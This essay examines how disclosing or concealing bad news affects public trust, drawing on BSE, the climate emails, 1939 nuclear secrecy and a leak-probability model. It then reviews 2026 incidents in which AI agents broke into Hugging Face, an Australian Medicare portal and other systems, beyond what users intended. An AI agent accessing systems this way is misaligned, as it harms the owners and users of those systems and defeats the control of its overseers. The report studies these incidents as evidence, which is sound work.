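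All these experiments compare confession with exposure, but an organisation with a secret also hopes that nobody will ever find out. Suppose that a company would lose 10 points of trust by confessing, 25 if it were exposed, and none if the secret stayed hidden. If the chance of exposure is below 40%, the company loses less trust on average by staying silent. Experiments on self-disclosure can help us estimate the difference between the losses from confession and exposure, but not the chance of exposure. They also can't show whether it would be right to leave a hospital's patients at risk because exposure was unlikely.

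### Mad cow disease

The best-known British case of official reassurance going wrong concerns bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that vets identified in 1986. In 1989 a scientific working party led by Sir Richard Southwood concluded that the disease was unlikely to harm people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

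On 20 March 1996 the government announced that eating infected beef was the most likely explanation for a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which destroys the brain. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

An inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that the government had not lied to the public about BSE. The government had believed that the risk to people was remote, and it ran a campaign of reassurance because it was anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction. Phillips called this campaign a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out. He also criticised the restrictions officials placed on information about the new disease in 1987, so there was some secrecy in the early months.

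On the whole, the government was more like the overconfident official in the vaccine experiment than a company hiding a test result, but people still felt betrayed. Many knew only that the government had told them beef was safe when it wasn't, and could not see what ministers had known or believed. A government trying to prevent panic can look as if it knew about the danger all along.

Beef sales fell by about 40% immediately after the announcement but mostly recovered over the next few years. By then the government had also banned meat from older cattle, so people had a better reason to eat beef than before, whether or not they trusted ministers again.

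The effect on trust is harder to determine because pollsters had not asked the right questions beforehand. In surveys by the polling company MORI, about 11% of Britons trusted government ministers to tell the truth in 1993 and about 12% in 1997. Trust in ministers was already so low that the scandal barely shows in these figures. MORI first asked about scientists in 1997, when about 63% trusted them, so nobody can tell whether that was lower than before 1996. By 2016 the figure had risen to about 80%, so any damage BSE did to the reputation of British scientists did not prevent trust in them from rising.

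The government also took responsibility for food safety away from the agriculture ministry, which had to promote farming as well as protect consumers, and gave it to a new Food Standards Agency that holds its board meetings in public. This change may have helped restore trust, but no comparison can separate its effect from that of the passage of time.

### The climate emails

In November 2009 a hacker released more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, a leading centre for research on past temperatures. Critics claimed that the emails proved scientists had manipulated data to exaggerate global warming. In some of the emails, scientists discussed how to avoid releasing information to critics, and one asked colleagues to delete messages about an international climate report.

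An independent review led by Sir Muir Russell found no reason to doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty. But it found that they had consistently been less open than they should have been, and that a graph prepared for a 1999 report was misleading because it came without an explanation of how they had combined different kinds of data. So the public learned of some real concealment along with a much larger accusation that the review rejected. Hyde treats the episode as an example of transparency, but it better illustrates what can happen when others reveal what a source has withheld.

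Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and his colleagues surveyed Americans about global warming in the autumn of 2008 and again about a month after the emails appeared. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information on global warming fell from 83% to 74%. Roughly three in ten people had heard of the emails, and about half of those said the story had lowered their trust in climate scientists.

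Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, who already tended to be more doubtful about climate change. Many of them could take the emails as proof of what they suspected. People who trusted climate scientists more, or disliked the politicians who attacked those scientists, had reason to accept a more innocent explanation. Even after the fall, Americans trusted scientists more than any other source of information about climate change.

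Over the same period, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, far more than the emails could explain, because most people had not heard about them. Leiserowitz and his colleagues concluded that the emails had a significant effect, but that the recession, unusually cold weather in parts of the country, and a new president's attempt to pass a climate law might also have contributed.

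By September 2012, the share of people who thought global warming was happening had returned to 70%. But people can regain that belief after a hot summer without trusting scientists any more than before. The figure also covers the whole public, while the loss of trust was concentrated among conservatives. The average could have recovered even if they remained suspicious, because everyone else could have become more convinced.

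### Whether trust can be repaired

No survey in either case followed the people who felt deceived to find out whether they forgave the source. Interviews give some idea of what such people want. *Trust in Transition*, a study of vaccination and long COVID in Britain, describes earlier research on Finnish parents who had refused some or all vaccines for their children. Some were generally suspicious of institutions such as the government and drug companies. Others had lost trust suddenly, usually after a vaccine appeared to cause unexpected harm.

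The Finnish researchers argued that trust lost this suddenly can be repaired if doctors take the parents' concerns seriously and if, where a vaccine did cause harm, the family gets medical and financial support. These parents need more than a better explanation of the risk. Similarly, a hospital that learns an AI company hid a fault from it may care less about a promise to be more open than about whether the company fixed the model, paid for the damage and let someone else check its next test results.

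## Whether a silence about AI risk could be kept

Keeping a secret damages trust only if someone discovers it. The case for delaying public discussion of AI risk therefore depends partly on whether everyone who knows about it could keep quiet for long enough. Physicists had a similar problem in 1939, when a few of them tried to stop colleagues from publishing research that could lead to an atomic bomb.

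### The physicists who tried to stop publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In a chain reaction, a neutron (a particle from an atom's core) makes an atom release two or more other neutrons, which do the same to further atoms. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes how Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the methods he had in mind at the time. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

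By January 1939 physicists knew that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Szilard, now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

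On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was the only other one doing a similar experiment. He said he might send a cable asking Joliot to withhold results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about uranium and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had given up. In March they published the finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

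The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Germany had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and after a long argument Fermi agreed to abide by the majority's wishes and asked the journal to wait. Szilard and his friends then won over the journal's editor, a rival group in Washington and two prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy was possible but went along with it. Under their plan, physicists would still submit papers to prove who had been first, but journals would not print them until it was safe.

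Joliot's team called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, and soon cabled that it would publish. The French believed in open science, and they expected somebody to break a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a news report that wrongly said an American group had already announced their discovery.

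On 22 April they published an estimate that each split atom released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, alerted their governments, which began to support research.

The physicists had more success in 1940. Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor. A senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly and chose deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, instead, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

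That June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. They published it because they hadn't seen the connection with splitting uranium. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking journal editors to let a committee see papers on the subject before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

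OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, treats the physicists' self-censorship as having largely collapsed when Joliot refused to cooperate. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives Szilard more credit, because he kept many sensitive results out of print. Both judgements are reasonable, because the physicists could not hide the possibility of a bomb, which an American news service had reported in February 1939, but they did hide some measurements that would have helped Germany build a reactor.

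Their experience supports withholding dangerous details more than it supports silence about the danger itself. They also cooperated only because of the war, at a time when few laboratories could do the experiments and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office. AI companies can build a model without submitting anything to a journal. As Kokotajlo points out, the wartime secrecy that followed also failed to keep the bomb project secret from the Soviet Union.

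### How fast secrets leak

Joliot's team discovered the neutrons for itself, so nobody had to betray Szilard for his plan to fail. A company's internal test result is more likely to come out through someone who already knows it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a mathematical model of this kind of exposure, in order to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would soon have come to light. If the number of people who know a secret stays the same, his formula is:

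L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one talks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this last figure as the average number of leaks per year and multiplies it by t to get x, the number expected over t years. The chance of no leaks in that time is exp(−x), which is about 2.718 raised to the power −x, so L is 1 − exp(−x).

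Suppose that 5,000 people know a secret and each has a four-in-a-million chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that the secret comes out is about 2% in a given year and about 18% within ten years. If 1,000 people know and each has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of revealing it, a figure chosen only for illustration, the secret has about a 38% chance of coming out within five years.

Grimes misapplied the formula to groups that shrink as their members die. Some of his curves fell over time, which is impossible for the chance that a secret has already come out. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers objected to the mathematics, and Grimes fixed it a month later in *Correction* (2016). When N changes, one has to add up the leak rate over the whole period instead of multiplying a single rate by t. The formula above is still right for a constant N, but an estimate for a company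 that is hiring quickly would need the corrected version.

The correction left another oddity in the formula. Grimes uses a probability as the yearly leak rate, so the rate can never exceed one, and the formula gives any secret at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year, even if a whole country knows it. This hardly matters for the groups in the two examples, for which multiplying together each member's chance of staying silent gives 18% and 39%.

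The value of p matters far more, and nobody knows it well. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin could have cured them; and bad forensic science at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and worked out what p would have to be. He got about 0.000004 for the first two and 0.000245 for the FBI, about 60 times higher.

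| People who know | p = 0.000004 (lowest estimate) | p = 0.0001 (illustrative) | p = 0.000245 (highest estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 38% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 86% | 97% |

These are the chances of exposure within five years. A secret that 1,000 people know could be almost safe or more likely than not to come out, depending on which of his cases it resembles.

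Even the individual estimates of p are doubtful. For the surveillance programme, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. If only 300 did, p was 100 times higher. He chose large numbers to be generous to people who believe in conspiracies. But he could use only secrets that had come out, and those that are still hidden may have had better keepers, in which case his estimates are too high. Grimes accepts this but thinks p is usually higher than his lowest estimate, since even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is also a secret that came out, so it has the same problem as his other cases.

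Grimes also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret. But the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors several hundred letters about the faulty work between 1992 and 1997, and the public learned of it only in 1998. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which restates the corrected model, treats leaks as independent events, but leakers can encourage one another, and a public punishment can frighten others into silence.

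### When silence would pay

As in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to confess, silence saves trust only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the trust lost on exposure, is smaller than the trust lost by telling people now. If exposure would lose 20 points of trust and telling people now would lose 6 (again invented numbers), silence would save trust only if the chance of exposure were below 30%.

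At an 18% chance of exposure, as in the first example, silence loses 3.6 points on average and is the better choice. At 38% it loses 7.6 points on average, and telling people now is better. With 1,000 people and a p of 0.0001, the chance of exposure passes 30% after about three years and nine months, so silence could be the better choice for a short period but not a long one.

This rule applies to an organisation that hopes to keep its secret forever. Advocates of delay plan to tell the public eventually, so they will lose some trust even if the silence holds. If telling people later lowers trust by the same 6 points, the average loss in the first example rises to about 8.5, more than the loss from telling them now. As long as exposure lowers trust more than telling people now, and telling them later lowers it at least as much as telling them now, delay can't reduce the average loss, however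 small the chance of exposure.

Delay is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the eventual announcement less damaging. Its advocates expect this because the announcement would come with a remedy. If the loss from the later announcement were only 2 points, the average loss under delay would be about 5.2 points in the first example and 8.8 in the second, and the break-even chance of exposure would be about 22%. But people might also ask why nobody had told them for ten years, which would make the later announcement more damaging.

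No experiment has measured these losses for AI, and the vaccine experiments did not test a proven secret.

The rule also leaves out safety, which may matter far more than trust. Fermi's measurement of carbon was worth hiding from Germany even if Americans had later discovered the secrecy and trusted physicists less. But a company that hid a fault in a model it sold to a hospital could protect its reputation while patients were harmed. Judged only by its effect on trust, a well-kept lie would be the right choice in both cases.

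### The people who already know

The general danger has been public knowledge since the letters of 2023. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies added their own, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later the total had passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

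Signing the letter took much less courage than defying an employer would, so these signatures don't show that 1,200 people would leak a secret. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a statement in which OpenAI supported the idea. Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of the signatories, withheld their names. Some may have wanted privacy, but many employees who would support a public warning may be unwilling to risk their jobs for one.

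A particular incident or test result is easier to hide, because perhaps only a dozen people know about it. Even at the highest of Grimes's estimates, a dozen people have only about a 1.5% chance of letting a secret out within five years. But a company that tells so few people excludes most of the colleagues who could help fix the fault. If it asks other teams for help, more people know the secret and a leak becomes more likely.

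Companies can also try to lower p. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing. OpenAI's exit terms pressured departing employees by putting money they had already earned at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

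The episode shows that such terms can fail, but not how often they succeed, because the public doesn't hear from employees who sign and keep their promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he was also free to help turn the terms into a scandal, and an attempt to prevent criticism gave the press something new to criticise.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and what the signatories feared was not yet illegal.

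Employees may still fear for their jobs. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but her former colleagues may be less willing to object whatever the reason was.

### What the law now protects

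California has closed part of the gap that the 2024 letter described. A state law with reporting rules in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law bans retaliation against "covered employees" who report critical risks, and each violation can cost a company up to $1 million. Hiding such an incident from the state is now itself illegal, so an employee who reveals a hidden incident is reporting lawbreaking as well as a danger.

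But the protection is narrower than it sounds. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. An engineer who isn't sure whether the law covers her may decide not to report her employer.

A federal bill would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no existing law had been broken. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November.

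On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers who knew of dangerous or possibly illegal conduct in AI development to report it (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes complaints through a confidential website. A New York law requiring large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*).

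Laws like these make it harder for a company to keep a dangerous incident to itself, but the government may not make the information public. California, for example, also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, and those summaries are confidential.

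## How AI companies disclosed their incidents in 2026 and how far the public trusts them

A law that makes companies report incidents can't help with an incident nobody has noticed. If an AI agent breaks into a website in June and its developer finds out in August, the developer can only have concealed the break-in after August, because its earlier silence was a failure of monitoring. How open a company was therefore depends on who told the public and how long after the company knew.

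The public learned about four of the 2026 incidents in four different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July at the latest | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 12 August at the latest | The Australian prime minister, on 24 September |
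| An incident in a Google test | May | September at the latest | A newspaper, before Google confirmed it in September |

OpenAI could not have been the first to report the Hugging Face attack, because it had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI admitted this before the end of July, which means it waited at most 11 days. That is hard to call concealment, but it is worrying that a company could fail to notice what its agents were doing.

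Anthropic was the only one of the three companies to report its incidents before anyone else did. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the incidents back to April, so nearly four months may have passed between the earliest one and the report. The test dates don't show whether Anthropic noticed the breaches in April and was slow to disclose them, or noticed in late July and reported them almost at once. They don't settle this for Google either, and a newspaper reported Google's case before the company did.

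### Ninety-seven days

The Medicare case is much better documented, because in November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and read some files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

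OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Two weeks later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public.

The public therefore heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian authorities, and the authorities knew for another 14 days without telling the public. A rule requiring immediate reports would have shortened only the second period. OpenAI could have shortened the first only by checking its agents' behaviour sooner.

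OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reports. California's limit for reporting a critical safety incident is about half as long, though this breach, which the Australian government described as low in impact, might not count as one. Albanese complained about the delay and about OpenAI's use of an email address meant for tip-offs from the public to give notice. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

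After that, the government could no longer say it was keeping quiet to protect the portal. Officials were still finding out what the agent had done, and an early announcement might have frightened people about their medical records. But they were also trying to manage the news, which was partly why OpenAI had waited twice as long. A ministerial briefing flagged the media interest in such incidents, and the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

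On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he apologised and said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately. OpenAI was also reviewing tests back to November 2025.

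Partial information has to be corrected later. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when Albanese announced the breach, he said the agent might have interacted with three other websites, and that his deputy thought those visits had been "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. The vaccine experiments suggest that a company can soften the reaction to such updates by saying at the start that the number may rise.

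Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI could then probably have kept the breach secret without losing any trust in Australia. Instead it reported the breach late, and the government criticised the delay. Another company might conclude that staying silent is safer. A legal duty to report would weaken that temptation by making silence an offence. The Australian government is considering such a duty, and OpenAI said it would welcome one.

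By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. After telling so many victims, it had little chance of hiding that there was a pattern, though it might have hidden any single incident.

### Poor ratings for the companies

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports the newest American poll, in which 33% of adults had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. According to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little and 22% none. Pew surveyed 1,754 people between 16 and 23 November 2026, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. Confidence was about as low in elected officials, at 32%, and slightly higher in business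 leaders, at 38%.

Pew Research Center's comparable figure for scientists, from a year earlier, was 77%. A health authority or university that admits bad news starts from a very different position than a technology company. However, the November question covered technology leaders in general, so some respondents may have been thinking about social media or online shopping.

Voters are no more trusting when pollsters ask about AI specifically. A poll of 1,566 registered voters in early May 2026, before that summer's incidents, asked which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Google came first, with 10%, while 59% chose none of the eight or weren't sure. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) also reports that voters with a negative view of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI outnumbered those with a positive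 view by 20 to 42 points. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had net positive ratings, averaging 20 points. Google and Microsoft build AI too, so a company's reputation seems to depend partly on what else it sells. Veleonis, a consultancy, advises businesses on public opinion, so it has an interest in finding that they have a problem.

Younger people are especially suspicious of the industry's leaders. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine prominent figures to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each figure, from 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*.

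In that poll, 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic and about 70% distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. Veleonis found the reverse, with Amodei 33 points below even and Altman 51 points below. The two polls covered different age groups and asked different questions, and many respondents may have barely known who Amodei was. Neither ranking is good evidence of whether people reward a company for reporting its own incidents.

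These ratings matter to the companies because they can affect the law. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. If openness makes people trust a company, it might therefore also make them less eager to regulate it, which would suit the company but perhaps not a campaigner who wants strict rules. However, the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated. People who dislike regulation for other reasons may think better of the companies it would restrict.

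### Why the trend can't isolate the delay

The longest series of polls taken before and after the incidents measures concern about AI rather than trust, so it doesn't show how late disclosure affected trust. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026.

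But IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that the figure had already reached 52% in 2023. Most of the rise among older people had happened by then, while concern kept growing among adults under 30, 55% of whom were more concerned than excited by June 2026.

Pew interviewed these 3,488 people between 22 and 28 June. An agent had broken into the Medicare portal a few days earlier, but none of them could have known about it, and the attack on Hugging Face was two weeks away. The Reuters/Ipsos polls of August and September were closer in time to the disclosures. The share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect rose slightly, but the rise was within the margin of error.

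Even a perfect series of poll questions about trust couldn't show which events changed people's minds. Suppose Pew repeats its November question in a year and finds that confidence in technology leaders has fallen from 33% to 28%. By then people will have heard about the break-ins and the delays, but also about employees warning of extinction, a dispute between the president and his critics, and jobs lost to AI. The poll also couldn't separate the effect of a delay from that of the break-in itself, because anyone who learned that OpenAI had waited 29 days also learned that its agent had broken into a government website.

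A comparison within Australia would have the same problem. In August 2026 JWS Research found that 44% of Australians viewed AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, The Straits Times reports. The survey came before Albanese's announcement, so it could serve as a baseline, but a second survey would measure the combined effect of the breach, the delay and the politicians' anger.

An experiment could separate the delay's effect on trust from the breach's. Researchers would give all participants the same account of an AI agent breaking into a government website, but randomly vary whether the company told the government the next day or four weeks later. Any difference in trust between the groups would be due to the delay. Researchers could also vary who told the public, as the research on self-disclosure does, and whether the company explained that it had been checking the facts. If the explanation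 removed most of the difference, people would be objecting to apparent secrecy rather than to the delay itself.

### What people hold against AI scientists

The public may judge the researchers who build AI differently from the executives who employ them. In February 2025 Walter and colleagues asked 1,716 American adults to respond to 13 statements about AI scientists and about scientists in general. These are some of the average scores, from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable.

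| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Catching mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| Taking responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 |

Respondents thought AI scientists were considerably less trustworthy than other scientists, but only slightly worse at catching mistakes and taking responsibility. They objected mainly to what the work might lead to, so a company that becomes quicker to admit errors might do little to change their main complaint. These opinions may have changed since the break-ins of 2026.

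In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter suggests that public unease about AI's unintended consequences calls for open and continuing assessment of how well industry self-regulation or government regulation works. This would give people evidence about whether anyone has the technology under control, which a company's prompt admission of an incident does not.

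### How far the vaccine and climate results carry over

Most experiments on openness are about vaccines, and the best survey evidence about a scandal is about climate scientists. In both cases the source started with more public trust than an AI company has.

In the used-car example, the worn gearbox lowered the buyer's estimate that the seller was honest from 50% to 33%. If she had started at 10%, her estimate would have fallen to about 5%, a loss of 5 points instead of 17, because she already expected something like this. But if the seller volunteers the fault, the suspicious buyer's estimate rises more than that of a buyer who started at 50%, because in this example only an honest seller would do that.

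Low trust should therefore make exposure less damaging to an AI company, and a voluntary admission more valuable, than the vaccine studies suggest. In practice, the company will gain less from an admission because the fault is in its own product, and less still if people think a victim or a journalist was about to reveal it anyway.

A company's need to make money could make innocent explanations harder to believe. People may assume that a health authority that takes four weeks to check its facts is being careful, but that a company that takes as long is protecting its sales. They don't always suspect companies, since few people in Stedtnitz and colleagues' survey suspected the vaccine manufacturer of lying. But an AI company might not get the same benefit of the doubt, especially if documents show when it found out.

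The climate emails mainly lowered trust among conservatives, who were already more sceptical. Walter and colleagues found that ideology accounted for about 31% of the variation in people's views of climate science in 2023, but only 2% for AI science in 2025. *AI Topline* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report on an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, also found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

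If no political party's supporters are inclined to excuse AI companies, a scandal should lower trust more evenly across the public than the climate emails did, and perhaps by more on average. People rate AI scientists as close to neutral for trustworthiness, which also suggests that many have not made up their minds, so news could shift their opinions further in either direction. The party gap that opened in 2026 may weaken both effects, because people who have taken a side are more likely to interpret an incident to suit that side.

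In the vaccine experiments, openness about a drawback raised trust but made people less willing to be vaccinated. News of an AI incident usually comes without an official recommendation that people can accept or refuse. An Australian who reads about the Medicare portal, for example, can't opt out of having an agent visit a government website. The main argument for withholding bad news about a vaccine is that people might refuse something good for them. That argument is much weaker for AI incidents, except with customers who can refuse the product, such as the hospital in the earlier example. People with no decision to make may also pay less attention, which would make every effect on trust smaller than in the experiments.

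Genetically modified food may be a closer comparison, because companies sold it and no health authority urged people to eat it. An opinion piece in IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who thought it safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, even though about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. The piece argues that trust in a technology depends on whether people think that it benefits society and that someone is managing it responsibly. If so, even a company with an excellent record of disclosure might not gain much trust while people believe that its owners will get the benefits and everyone else will bear the risks.

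AI companies also disclose repeatedly. Participants in the vaccine experiments read about a single problem with one vaccine, whereas Australians heard within about ten weeks about the attack on Hugging Face, then six more incidents, and then Medicare. Each report may make OpenAI look more honest, but together they make it look less able to control its systems. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much trust a company gains from later disclosures.

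Finally, scientists agree far more about vaccines than AI experts do about the chance of catastrophe. People tend to react worse to uncertainty when it comes from experts disagreeing, so a researcher who admits that others dispute her forecast may lose more trust than the vaccine experiments would predict. She is also less likely to be shown to be wrong, because a vaccine's effectiveness becomes clear within months, while a forecast of a 20% chance of extinction can go unrefuted for decades.

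This difference matters much less for incidents. Nobody disputes that the agent entered the Medicare portal, and OpenAI, the Australian government and the security services could all examine the records. The vaccine results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a company reports a break-in than to what happens when a researcher warns that AI could kill everyone.
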